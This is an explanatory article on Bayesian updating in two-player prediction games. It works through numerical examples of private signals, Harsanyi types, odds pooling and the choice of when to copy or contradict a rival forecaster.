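# Bayesian updating in strategic prediction: learning from a private signal and a rival's action

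## What is a prediction game with private signals?

In a prediction game, several people forecast the same unknown fact, and each person's reward depends on the others' forecasts as well as their own. Economists use such games to study forecasting agencies, investors choosing among assets, firms in a research race, and others whose employers or customers compare them with their peers. In a game with private signals, each predictor also has some evidence that rivals cannot see, so predictors compete with their rivals for credit but may also learn from them.

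In game theory, a game has at least a set of players, a set of actions open to each player, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number to how much that player values each possible outcome (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). The outcome depends on everyone's actions, so each player needs some view of what the others will do before choosing an action.

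### Two forecasters, two states

The smallest case worth studying has two players and two possible answers. *Endogenous Timing of Actions under Conflict* (Young-Ro Yoon, 2007) presents a model of this kind, which serves as a running example here with two numbers filled in. Two agencies, A and B, forecast whether demand in an industry will be high (H) or low (L) next year. The unknown fact, H or L, is called the *state*. Before seeing any evidence, both agencies think H and L are equally likely. This starting belief is called the *prior*, and it is symmetric because it gives each state a probability of one half.

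Each agency then receives a *private signal*, an imperfect clue that only it can see. The signal reads h (suggesting H) or l (suggesting L). Suppose A has run a small survey and B a large one. Whichever state is true, A's signal points to it 60% of the time and B's 80% of the time, so the signals have *precisions* of 0.6 and 0.8. Yoon's model allows any precision strictly between 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and 1, which would reveal the state with certainty. Both players know both precisions, but neither knows what the other's survey found. A therefore knows that B has the better survey, and B knows that A knows this.

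The game also assumes that the two signals are independent *given the state*. Once the state is fixed, an error in A's survey doesn't change the probability of an error in B's. If the state is H, both signals read h with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The signals are still related because both track the same fact, so they agree 56% of the time, compared with 50% for two fair coins. Two agencies that had bought the same faulty dataset would break the assumption, since their errors would tend to occur together.

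### From a signal to a probability

Suppose A's signal is h. A can find the *posterior*, the probability of H given this signal, by counting cases. In 1,000 years like this one, about 500 are H years and 500 are L years. A's survey reads h in 300 of the H years (60%) and, by mistake, in 200 of the L years (40%). So A sees h in 500 years, and 300 of them are H years. The posterior is 300/500, or 0.6.

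Bayes' rule is the same count in symbols. The probability of H given h is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of h:

P(H | h) = P(h | H) × P(H) / [P(h | H) × P(H) + P(h | L) × P(L)]

With precision p and a prior of one half, this becomes

P(H | h) = ½p / [½p + ½(1 − p)] = p

The prior probabilities of one half cancel, so the posterior equals the precision, which is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. Precision is the chance of the signal given the state, whereas the posterior is the chance of the state given the signal, and the two are equal here only because the prior is symmetric. If both agencies had instead started out thinking H only 20% likely, an h signal would raise the probability of H to exactly 0.5 for B and about 0.27 for A. A would then still do better to bet on L, even though its own survey pointed to H.

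### What a prediction pays

A posterior alone does not tell an agency what to announce, because its pay depends on the rival's forecast too. Yoon (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Valuable Information within Competitive Environments*, used this payoff table:

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A is right** | A gets +1, B gets +1 | A gets γ, B gets −φ |
| **A is wrong** | A gets −φ, B gets γ | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

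A forecaster who is right when the other is wrong receives the *lone reward* γ (gamma), and one who is wrong when the other is right receives the *lone penalty* φ (phi). Both γ and φ are greater than 1. When both forecasters are right, they share the credit, and when both are wrong, they share the blame. Agreeing with a rival therefore reduces a forecaster's reward if the forecast is right and its penalty if the forecast is wrong, but the forecaster cannot know in advance which will apply.

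In Yoon's account, whether γ or φ is larger depends on how hard the task is. An easy task earns little praise for success and heavy blame for failure, so φ is larger. The reverse is true of a hard task. Yoon's example is a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick in football, who has much to gain and almost nothing to lose because everyone expects the kicker to score. In Yoon's 2007 model, the lone reward and lone penalty are equal, and setting both to 1 removes the rivalry because each player's payoff then depends only on whether its own forecast is right. In every version, the worst payoff for a correct forecast (+1) is higher than the best payoff for a wrong one (−1), so a player always does better by being right.

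A player chooses by comparing the *conditional expectation* of each action, which is its average payoff given what the player knows or supposes. Suppose B holds an h signal and A is certain to announce whatever B announces. If B predicts H, both are right with probability 0.8 and both are wrong with probability 0.2, so B expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For any precision p the expectation is 2p − 1, so A would expect only 0.2 in the same position. Now suppose the rival is certain to say the opposite. B's expectation from predicting H becomes 0.8γ − 0.2φ. With γ and φ both equal to 2, that is 1.2, twice what B expects when the rival agrees. A would expect 0.4 under the same terms, but if the penalty φ for being wrong alone rose to 5, A's expectation would drop to −0.8, even though A's evidence about the state would be just as strong.

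The numbers in the payoff table count as utilities, so this average is the player's *expected utility*. In the standard theory, a rational player picks the action that maximizes it. The same theory applies when the player faces a rival. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treated the acts of other agents, like chance events and natural disasters, as "just facts about an uncertain world". A forecaster can therefore assign probabilities to a rival's actions as it would to any other uncertain event.

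A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what a player will do for each signal it might receive. When A and B must announce at the same time, each has four strategies, leaving aside random choice: predict what the signal suggests (*truthful prediction*), predict the reverse, always predict H, or always predict L. A *best response* is an action or strategy that gives the highest expected utility against what the other players are doing. For example, if A is sure to copy B, B's best response after an h signal is to predict H, since that yields 0.6 and predicting L yields −0.6.

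### Harsanyi's types

Those calculations took the rival's behaviour as given, but in the real problem A has to work it out. A's best choice depends on what B will announce. That depends on B's signal, which A cannot see, and on what B expects A to do. B's expectation depends in turn on what B thinks A thinks about B. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, John Harsanyi (1967) blamed this infinite regress for game theory's lack of progress on games whose players do not fully know one another's circumstances. His example was two firms competing on price, where neither firm knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own.

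Harsanyi modeled players' uncertainty about the rules of a game by adding an imaginary lottery at the start. Nature draws a *type* for each player, meaning everything that player privately knows or is. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery, which Harsanyi called the basic probability distribution and later writers call the *common prior*. After seeing its own type, a player uses Bayes' rule to update these odds and get probabilities for the other players' types. The players now know the rules and just haven't seen some of the draws, as in a card game, and game theorists already knew how to analyze such games.

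In the running example a player's type is just its signal, and the whole lottery fits in a small table:

| State | A: h, B: h | A: h, B: l | A: l, B: h | A: l, B: l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| **L** | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Each entry multiplies the prior by the two signal probabilities; the first is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8. If A holds h, it discards the two right-hand columns, and the remaining entries add up to 0.5. The entries in the column where B also holds h add up to 0.28, so A puts the chance that B's signal matches its own at 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. A can also work out what B believes. If B holds h, B discards the second and fourth columns and puts the chance that A holds h at 0.56. The same eight entries determine every further layer of what A thinks B thinks, so nobody has to build the layers one at a time.

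A player's type can include more than a signal. In Yoon's 2008 model, only one of the two forecasters has a signal. The other doesn't know what the signal is, and knows only that its precision is equally likely to be any value between one half and 1. The informed player's type therefore consists of both the signal and its precision.

The common prior is the disputed part of this construction. It amounts to the view, usually called the "Harsanyi doctrine" and described in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, that people with the same information would hold the same probabilities, so every difference of opinion comes from a difference in information. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists who let people have their own tastes so rarely let them have their own probabilities. Harsanyi himself, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by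 \`Bayesian' Players, Part III*, separated "consistent" games, where one basic distribution can generate all the players' beliefs, from "inconsistent" ones, where none can. The running example becomes inconsistent if A believes that its own survey is right 90% of the time, B is sure that the figure is 60%, and each knows the other's opinion, because no single table of probabilities yields both beliefs. The common prior is a fair description of a laboratory experiment where the experimenter can announce the odds to everyone, but it is an idealisation for professional forecasters who rate their own ability highly.

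### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. Harsanyi proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968) that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery correspond exactly to what he called the Bayesian equilibrium points of the original game. These are now called *Bayesian Nash equilibria*. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy picks, for each type the player could be, the action with the highest expected utility, given the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the other players' types and the strategies those types follow.

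B's strategy has to cover even the signal B did not receive, because A does not know which signal B received and must weigh both. The game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that each possible type be pictured as a different person. Two people would then share the role of B, one for each signal, and both would commit to a forecast before a lottery decided whose forecast counted.

Truthful prediction by both players passes the test when the two agencies announce simultaneously. Suppose B is truthful and A holds h. Four things can happen. With probability 0.48 the state is H and B says H, and with probability 0.12 the state is H and B says L. The state is L with B saying H in 0.08 of cases, and L with B saying L in the remaining 0.32. Reading the payoffs off the table, A expects

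- from predicting H: 0.48 + 0.12γ − 0.08 − 0.32φ = 0.40 + 0.12γ − 0.32φ
- from predicting L: −0.48φ − 0.12 + 0.08γ + 0.32 = 0.20 + 0.08γ − 0.48φ

The first exceeds the second by 0.20 + 0.04γ + 0.16φ, which is positive for any lone reward and penalty. The same calculation for B gives a wider margin, and the l signals mirror the h signals. So neither agency can gain by predicting against its signal if the other follows its own. With γ = φ = 2, A's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 0 and B's is 0.8.

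That equilibrium need not be the only one. Suppose the lone reward is very large, say γ = 12 against φ = 2, and that B always says H and A always says L, whatever their surveys show. B is most tempted to switch when its signal is l. Staying with H then gives B a 20% chance of 12 and an 80% chance of −2, an average of 0.8, while joining A on L would average only 0.6. A also does better by staying with L. Neither player gains from using its private signal, so an observer would learn nothing about the state from either forecast.

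### Two meanings of "signal"

The word "signal" has a second use in economics. A private signal is a clue that a player *receives*, whereas a signal in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is something that a person *displays*. An employer cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education and uses it to update its probabilities from a prior to a posterior. Spence used "signals" for visible characteristics that applicants can alter, such as education, and "indices" for those they cannot, such as age. A's survey result is neither, because only A can see it. A's forecast is closer to a signal in Spence's sense, because it is visible and A chooses it.

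*Signalling* is choosing an action based partly on what others will infer from it. When A and B announce at the same moment, signalling is impossible because neither can react to the other. If A announces first and B listens, A may choose its announcement to influence B. The solution then has to specify what B will believe after each possible announcement, as a refinement called perfect Bayesian equilibrium does. But even if A simply reports what its survey suggests, without trying to influence B, B learns A's private signal from the announcement and then has two clues about the state instead of one.

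## How does a predictor combine its own signal with a rival's action?

A player who moves second sees the rival's forecast but not the survey behind it. To learn from the forecast, the follower has to infer the signal that probably led to it, and then use both signals to infer the state.

Suppose A's survey reads h, and B has already predicted L. If A believes that B predicts truthfully, A can infer that B's survey read l and update as if it had seen both surveys. In an H year, the probability that A reads h and B reads l is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. In an L year, it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. H years and L years are equally likely, so the probability of H given both signals is 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, compared with 0.6 based on A's survey alone. If B had predicted H instead, the two joint probabilities would be 0.48 and 0.08, and the probability of H would be 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86.

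Yoon gives the general formulas for precisions pA and pB:

P(H | A has h, B has h) = pA pB / [pA pB + (1 − pA)(1 − pB)]

P(H | A has h, B has l) = pA(1 − pB) / [pA(1 − pB) + (1 − pA)pB]

If the signals conflict and pB is even slightly greater than pA, the probability of H is below one half. If B holds l and hears a truthful A predict H, B also puts H at 0.27, because the two agencies started from the same prior and now have the same two signals. Only A changes its mind about which outcome is more likely, because B's survey was more accurate.

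A could infer B's signal directly from B's forecast because A assumed B was truthful. Yoon also works through the opposite case, in which A believes that B has predicted against its signal. B's forecast of H is then evidence that B's signal was l, so if A's own signal is h, A should lower its probability of H from 0.6 to 0.27. If B forecasts H whatever its survey shows, as in the equilibrium with the very large lone reward, its forecast gives A no information and A should stay at 0.6.

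One rule covers all these cases. For each state, the follower lists the signals the rival might hold, multiplies the chance of each signal by the chance that the rival would take the observed action after it, and adds up the results:

P(action | state) = sum over signals of P(signal | state) × P(action | signal)

This probability then replaces the signal's probability in Bayes' rule. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) uses a sum of this kind to update what a network of agents should believe after each new action.

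### Adding up the evidence in log-odds

The same calculation is simpler in *odds*, the probability of H divided by the probability of L. With an even prior, A's h signal gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and B's gives 0.8/0.2 = 4. An l signal gives the reciprocal. Because the signals are independent given the state, their odds multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

| What A knows | Odds of H | Log-odds of H | Probability of H |
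|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal h | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Own signal h, B truthfully predicts H | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.41 + 1.39 = 1.79 | 0.86 |
| Own signal h, B truthfully predicts L | 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 | 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98 | 0.27 |

(The logarithms are natural, and the sums use unrounded figures.) Log-odds of zero mean the states are equally likely, so a player who cares only about being right should predict H when the total is positive and L when it is negative. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) derive the general form for any number of earlier players, in which a player's final log-odds are the log-odds implied by the earlier players' actions plus the log-odds of its own signal.

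Log-odds also give the evidence a common unit. B's survey weighs about 3.4 times as much as A's, so three independent surveys of A's quality pointing the other way could not outweigh it, but four could. Two opposing signals of equal precision cancel exactly, so, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, a player who has collected many signals of the same precision needs to know only how many more h's there were than l's.

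When the two agencies agree, the combined probability of 0.86 is higher than either agency reached alone. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this *synergy* and defend it against the common proposal that people should average their probabilities. Averaging 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.7, so B would become less confident on hearing that A agreed with it. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure of the same one. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence, while multiplying the odds raises it to about 99.9%. Averaging one report at a time also makes the answer depend on the order of the reports. Someone at 0.3 who averages with a colleague at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends up at 0.6, but the reverse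 order gives 0.525. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63 in either order.

Easwaran et al. offer multiplication as a shortcut for someone who learns a colleague's probability but not the evidence behind it. A full Bayesian calculation would require a probability, fixed in advance, for every opinion the colleague might report. Even two yes-or-no questions and two colleagues who round to the nearest tenth produce more than 300,000 combinations. The shortcut matches the full calculation if the colleague's chance of reporting a probability q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. B meets this condition exactly, because it arrives at 0.8 for H in 80% of H years and 20% of L years.

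The shortcut can fail when the evidence bears on the chance of an event rather than the event itself. Suppose two people draw a coin from an urn that holds fair coins and coins biased two to one towards heads. Based on separate evidence about the mix, each puts the chance of heads at 0.6. Multiplying their odds would give 0.69, which is impossible because no coin in the urn lands heads more than two thirds of the time. Easwaran and colleagues instead multiply the odds that the coin is biased. Each person must think this is 60% likely, so together they should put it at 69%, which makes the probability of heads about 0.62 (the paper gives 0.63). Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, likewise argue that multiplication is specially suited to opinions about hypotheses concerning chances. According to a result by Dietrich, which *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024)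 builds on, multiplying such opinions effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

### When the rival may not be truthful

A may be unsure whether B is truthful. Let λ (lambda) be the probability that B predicts what its signal suggests, and suppose that otherwise B predicts the reverse. In an H year, B says H either because it has an h signal and is truthful, with probability 0.8λ, or because it has an l signal and reverses it, with probability 0.2(1 − λ). The total is

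0.8λ + 0.2(1 − λ) = 0.2 + 0.6λ

This is the *effective precision* of B's forecast, and A can use it as it would use the precision of a signal. At λ = 0.9 it is 0.74. If A holds h, a forecast of L would then lower its estimate from 0.6 to about 0.35, compared with 0.27 if B were certain to be truthful. A should believe B over its own survey only if the effective precision is above 0.6, which requires λ to be above 2/3, meaning the chance that B is untruthful must be less than one in three.

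At λ = 1/2, the effective precision is 0.5, and the forecast gives no information about the state. When λ is below 1/2, a forecast of H is evidence for L. If λ is less than 1/3, this reversed evidence is stronger than A's own survey, and A should believe the opposite of whatever B predicts. Easwaran and colleagues call such a source an *anti-expert* and suggest that most people know of film critics and political pundits they treat this way.

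These thresholds depend on what an untruthful B does. If it tosses a coin instead of reversing its signal, the effective precision is 0.8λ + 0.5(1 − λ) = 0.5 + 0.3λ, and A should side with B when λ is above 1/3. Because a coin toss only adds noise, B's forecast is never evidence against the outcome it predicts.

A rival may also be suspected of bias in only one direction. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, model an online market in which some buyers are fakes who always appear to buy, to make a product look good. The equivalent here is a probability ε (epsilon) that B says H regardless of its survey, perhaps to please a client. B then says H with probability 0.8 + 0.2ε in an H year and 0.2 + 0.8ε in an L year. With ε = 1/4 these are 0.85 and 0.40, so a forecast of H multiplies the odds of H by about 2.1 instead of 4. Only an honest B says L, so a forecast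 of L still multiplies the odds of L by 4 (its probability is 0.15 in an H year and 0.60 in an L year).

If A holds l and B says H, A should follow its own survey when ε is above 1/2. If A holds h and B says L, A should believe B however large ε is. Poojary and Berry contrast their fakes with random errors in recording people's choices, which would weaken both reports equally. *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (2024) adds a second kind of fake that always says no. Both reports are then weaker evidence, and if the two kinds of fake are equally common, the calculation is the same as when B sometimes chooses its report by tossing a coin.

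### What the symmetric prior simplifies

The full rule for odds has one more factor:

odds of H after the evidence = prior odds × odds from A's signal × odds from B's action

With a symmetric prior, the prior odds are 1 (log odds of 0), so they drop out. The h and l cases are also symmetric, so one calculation covers both. The probability of H is 0.27 when A holds h and B forecasts L, and the probability of L is the same when A holds l and B forecasts H.

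Suppose instead that both agencies start out thinking H is 70% likely, so the prior odds are 7/3. If A holds h and a truthful B predicts L, the odds of H are 7/3 × 0.375 = 0.875. The probability of H is then about 0.47 instead of 0.27, so L is still the better guess, but only slightly. If A holds l and B predicts H, the probability of H is about 0.86. The two conflicts are no longer symmetric because the prior opposes B's prediction in the first and supports it in the second. If the prior were above 8/11 (about 0.73), A would favour H in the first conflict too, even though B has the better survey.

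Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022), in *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, keep the prior and the evidence apart by labelling each signal with the posterior it would produce from an even prior. A player whose belief in a state is p after watching others, and who then receives a signal labelled q, ends up with

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

This is at least one half when q is at least 1 − p. In the running example, A's belief in H after a truthful forecast of L is 0.2, so its own survey would need a precision of 0.8 to raise that belief to one half. With a prior of 0.7, the same forecast leaves A's belief at about 0.37, and the survey would need a precision of about 0.63, slightly more than its actual precision of 0.6.

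An uneven prior also causes an error if the players announce probabilities and multiply the odds, because each probability already includes the prior. Starting from 0.7, A's h signal alone raises the probability to 0.78, and B's alone raises it to 0.90. Multiplying the two odds counts the prior twice and gives a probability of 0.97, but the right answer is 0.93. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the mistake with three friends planning a beach day in Southern California, who all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If each says 0.8, none has told the others anything new, but multiplying their odds would make sunshine 98% likely. Dividing the product by the prior odds once for every person after the first corrects the error and brings the friends back to 0.8.

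### Forecasting a quantity

A predictor can also count the prior twice when the forecast is a number. Suppose A and B now predict the percentage growth in demand, and that the prior and the errors in both surveys follow normal distributions (bell curves). Precision now means one divided by the variance, so a narrow curve has a high precision. Under Bayes' rule, the best estimate is the average of the prior mean and the signals, each weighted by its precision, and the precision of that estimate is the sum of the weights.

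Let the prior have mean 0 and precision 1. A's signal is 2, with precision 1, so on its own A would forecast (0 + 2)/2 = 1. B's signal has precision 2, and B honestly forecasts 2. A shouldn't treat that 2 as B's signal, because B has already pulled its signal towards the prior. If the signal was s, B's forecast was

(1 × 0 + 2 × s) / 3 = 2

so s must have been 3. A can now combine the prior with both signals:

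(1 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 4 = 2

The answer equals B's forecast only because A's signal was also 2. That signal does not change B's estimate but raises its precision from 3 to 4.

The simple average of the two honest forecasts, 1 and 2, is 1.5. Weighting them by their precisions, 2 and 3, improves this only to 1.6. Both figures are too close to the prior mean of 0 because each forecast already includes the prior, so averaging them counts it twice. Subtracting one copy of the prior gives the correct forecast: (2 × 1 + 3 × 2 − 1 × 0)/(2 + 3 − 1) = 2.

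Forecasting researchers call this kind of correction *extremizing*, which means moving an average forecast further from the prior. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads estimates the chance of heads at 2/3, so if both see heads, their average is also 2/3. But the correct estimate after two heads in two flips is 3/4. The average is too low because each expert has updated on only one flip, and averaging their estimates doesn't combine the evidence from both. In the growth example, the precision-weighted average of 1.6 needs to be multiplied by 1.25. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) also recommends extremizing a weighted average, and finds that this is likely to help most when the forecasters' information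 overlaps little.

### When the signals are correlated

Multiplying odds, or adding log-odds, is correct only when the signals are independent given the state. If the agencies share some of their data, A needs to know both the two precisions and how often the surveys are right together. The following table keeps the precisions at 0.6 and 0.8, makes the correlation the same in both states, and varies only how often the surveys are right together.

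| Relation between the surveys | Chance that both are right | P(H) if both read h | P(H) if A reads h and B reads l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the state | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| A's survey is a noisy copy of B's | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A is right only when B is right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |

If A's survey is a noisy copy of B's, it adds nothing, and A should adopt B's probability. In the last case, agreement with A should make B *less* confident than the 0.8 its own survey gives. B is right whenever the surveys disagree, so all of B's errors fall among the cases in which they agree. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) makes the same point about combining experts. Shared information usually reduces how far the average forecast should move away from the prior, and can require moving it back towards the prior. The paper notes that such overlap is common because experts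 often have similar training or use similar models.

Players often don't know how their signals are correlated. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) look for the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff across all possible correlations. With two states and two actions, that strategy is to use the best source and ignore the rest. For A, this means following a truthful B. A loses no accuracy by doing so in the running example, because B's survey outweighs A's in every row of the table, and the correlation changes only how confident A should be. A player with several independent sources could do much worse by ignoring all but one, since four surveys of A's quality can together outweigh B's. With more than two actions, the robust strategy can use several sources, assigning each comparison between actions to the source that is best at it.

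Conversation can make people's reports correlated even when their original evidence was independent. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three people, one with a probability of 0.8 and two with 0.6. The two at 0.6 talk first, multiply their odds, and both move to 0.69. If the person at 0.8 then treats their reports as independent, the result is 0.95. The right answer is 0.90, because both reports rest on the same pair of signals. Engineers call this kind of double counting *data incest*. Easwaran and colleagues correct for it by giving each report a weight of one half, which means halving its log-odds before adding. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlation in general.

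### What a yes-or-no forecast hides

So far, a truthful forecast from B has revealed everything B knew, because B had only two possible signals and made a different forecast for each. This is no longer true if the quality of B's survey varies. Suppose the survey has a precision of 0.9 in three years out of four, and in the fourth it fails and gives h or l at random. B knows when the survey has failed, but it must predict something, so it follows the survey anyway. B's forecasts are still right 80% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5).

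If A holds l and hears B predict H, it can only use that average, so it should put H at about 0.73. A would learn more if B stated a probability. If B said 0.9, A should put H at about 0.86. If B said 0.5, A would rely on its own survey and put H at 0.4, making L more likely. Always following B's yes-or-no forecasts would make A right 80% of the time. If B gave honest probabilities, A would be right 82.5% of the time, because it could follow B in the good years and its own survey, which is right 60% of the time, in the others.

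A forecast alone hides information when several signals lead to the same action. Bikhchandani and colleagues attribute this to a coarse set of actions, and the problem becomes more serious when many people predict in turn. Offering more options usually makes forecasts more informative, but not always. In one of their examples, the truth is either 0 or 1, and forecasters have signals with a precision of 0.7 and lose the square of the distance between their forecast and the truth. If the only options are 0 and 1, the first forecaster follows its signal, so its choice reveals the signal. If ½ is added, the forecaster chooses ½ whatever its signal, since this cuts its expected loss from 0.3 to 0.25, and its forecast reveals nothing. Under the same rule, A would also always choose ½, while B would still choose 0 or 1. With five evenly spaced options, the forecaster with the 0.7 signal would choose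 0.75 after one signal and 0.25 after the other, so its forecast would again reveal the signal.

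## When should a predictor copy its rival, and when contradict it?

A hears B's forecast before choosing its own, and B's forecast affects that choice in two ways. It is evidence about which state is true, and it determines whether A would share the credit or blame or take it alone. When the reward for being right alone equals the penalty for being wrong alone, only the evidence affects what A should do.

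To see why, set φ = γ. If B turns out to be right, A gets 1 for being right too and −γ for being wrong, a difference of 1 + γ. If B is wrong, A gets γ for being right and −1 for being wrong, which is again a difference of 1 + γ. A does better by γ − 1 when B is wrong, but it collects that amount whether its own forecast is right or wrong, so the amount can't favour either forecast. If A's probability for H is q, predicting H beats predicting L by

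(1 + γ)q − (1 + γ)(1 − q) = (1 + γ)(2q − 1)

This is positive whenever q is above one half, so A should back the likelier state. The same argument applies to B.

The main result of Yoon's 2007 model follows from the posteriors. When the surveys conflict, only A changes its mind about which state is more likely, so B always follows its own survey. A follows its own survey if it predicts first or at the same time as B, but copies B if it predicts second and B's prediction contradicts A's survey. These rules don't depend on the exact precisions because, as Yoon points out, the players only need to know which of them is better informed. Copying changes A's forecast only in the 44% of years when the two surveys conflict.

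### Follower, leader and simultaneous player

The three positions call for different calculations, because a player's position determines how much it knows about its rival when it chooses.

| Position | What the player knows | What the player averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | Its own signal and the rival's forecast | The two states |
| Leader | Its own signal | The states, the rival's possible signals, and the rival's reply in each case |
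| Simultaneous player | Its own signal | The states, the rival's possible signals, and the forecast it expects after each signal |

Suppose γ = φ = 2, A's survey reads h, and A predicts after a truthful B. If B has predicted L, B is right with probability 8/11. A's expected payoff from copying B is 8/11 − 3/11, or about 0.45, and from contradicting B it is 2 × 3/11 − 2 × 8/11, or about −0.91. If B has predicted H, the two surveys agree and B is right with probability 6/7. A's expected payoff is then about 0.71 from copying B and about −1.43 from contradicting B.

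If the agencies announce simultaneously, A has to consider both of B's possible signals. If A thinks B reports its signal truthfully, A expects 0 from predicting H and −0.6 from predicting L. If A thinks B reverses its signal, A expects 0.6 from H and 0 from L. A's guess about B's strategy changes both figures, but predicting H is better by 0.6 in either case.

A leader must consider that its forecast may change its rival's. When A leads, this makes no difference, because B follows its own survey whatever A says, and A's figures are the same as in simultaneous play. When B leads, A copies it, so B can expect 0.6, the figure found earlier for a player whose rival always agrees. B should still be truthful, but the advantage of doing so is smaller than in simultaneous play. B can never be right alone or wrong alone, so being right instead of wrong gains it only 2 (the difference between 1 and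 −1) instead of 3.

Averaging over everything each player might see gives these expected payoffs:

| Order of play | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A leads | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B leads | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The differences come entirely from the years in which the surveys conflict. In 100 typical years, B's survey is right and A's is wrong in 32, and A's is right and B's is wrong in 12. Copying raises A's payoff from −2 to 1 in each of the 32 years and lowers it from 2 to −1 in each of the 12, a net gain of 60, or 0.6 a year. It lowers B's payoff from 2 to 1 in each of the 32 years and raises it from −2 to −1 in each of the 12, a net loss of 20, or 0.2 a year. A gains three times as much from copying as B loses, and both agencies would rather go second.

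### When the lone reward and lone penalty differ

If γ and φ are not equal, the two effects of B's forecast no longer separate so neatly. Let r be the probability that the rival's forecast is right, given everything the follower knows. If the rival is right, matching it pays 1 and opposing it pays −φ, so matching gains 1 + φ. If the rival is wrong, opposing it pays γ and matching it pays −1, so opposing gains 1 + γ. Copying is better when r(1 + φ) is greater than (1 − r)(1 + γ), which means

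r > (1 + γ) / (2 + γ + φ)

Yoon's 2008 paper gives this cutoff for a follower with no signal of its own, in which case r is simply the leader's precision. The same cutoff works for an informed follower, provided that r takes the follower's own signal into account. For A facing a truthful B, r is 8/11 (about 0.73) when the surveys conflict and 6/7 (about 0.86) when they agree. With the lone penalty fixed at 1.5, A's best response depends on the lone reward as follows:

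| Lone reward γ | Cutoff | Surveys conflict (r ≈ 0.73) | Surveys agree (r ≈ 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | Copy B | Predict the same as B |
| 6 | 0.74 | Contradict B | Predict the same as B |
| 15 | 0.86 | Contradict B | Contradict B |

(Before rounding, the last cutoff is 0.865 and the last value of r is 0.857.) In a conflict, A switches from copying its rival to contradicting it at γ ≈ 5.67. Above γ = 14, A predicts against both surveys.

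When γ is 6, A always forecasts what its own survey suggests. When the surveys disagree, A believes that B is probably right but bets on the 3 in 11 chance that B is wrong, so an outsider might mistakenly think that A trusts its own survey more than B's. Compared with copying B, this strategy raises A's expected payoff over all years only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, and lowers the share of its forecasts that are right from 80% to 60%.

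A large lone penalty can have the opposite effect on B. Suppose γ is 1.5, φ is 6, and B predicts second. The cutoff is now about 0.26. If A has contradicted B's survey, A is right with probability 3/11, or about 0.27, so B should copy A even though A is probably wrong. B loses 0.45 on average by copying A and 0.55 by contradicting it. Yoon's result that B always follows its own signal therefore depends on the reward and penalty being equal.

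In simultaneous play, by contrast, truthful prediction by both players is an equilibrium for any γ and φ. A truthful B is right equally often in H years and L years, so being right is worth 0.8(1 + φ) + 0.2(1 + γ) to A in either state. This value differs between states only if A expects B to be right more often in one than in the other. In the equilibrium described earlier with γ = 12 and φ = 2, B always says H, so being right is worth 3 to A in an H year and 13 in an L year. A therefore says L even when its survey reads h.

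### Evidence and payoff effects

In log-odds, the evidence and the payoffs each have their own term. The follower copies when

log-odds that the rival is right > ln[(1 + γ) / (1 + φ)]

The left side contains only evidence, and in a conflict it is B's 1.39 minus A's 0.41, or 0.98. The right side contains only payoffs. It is zero when γ = φ, 0.47 when φ = 1.5 and γ = 3, and 1.03 when γ rises to 6 with φ still 1.5. A better survey for B can therefore have the same effect on A's choice as a smaller lone reward, and someone who saw only that A copied B could not tell how much each contributed.

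Economists have studied a similar split in models of *congestion*, where an action becomes less attractive as more people take it, like a restaurant with a lengthening queue. Heinsalu (2019), in *Herding driven by the desire to differ*, gives each player 1 for choosing the action that matches the state and subtracts k times the share of earlier players who chose the same action. A player with one predecessor should then copy it only if the predecessor is right with probability above (1 + k)/2. This is the same as the cutoff in the prediction game if

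k = (γ − φ) / (2 + γ + φ)

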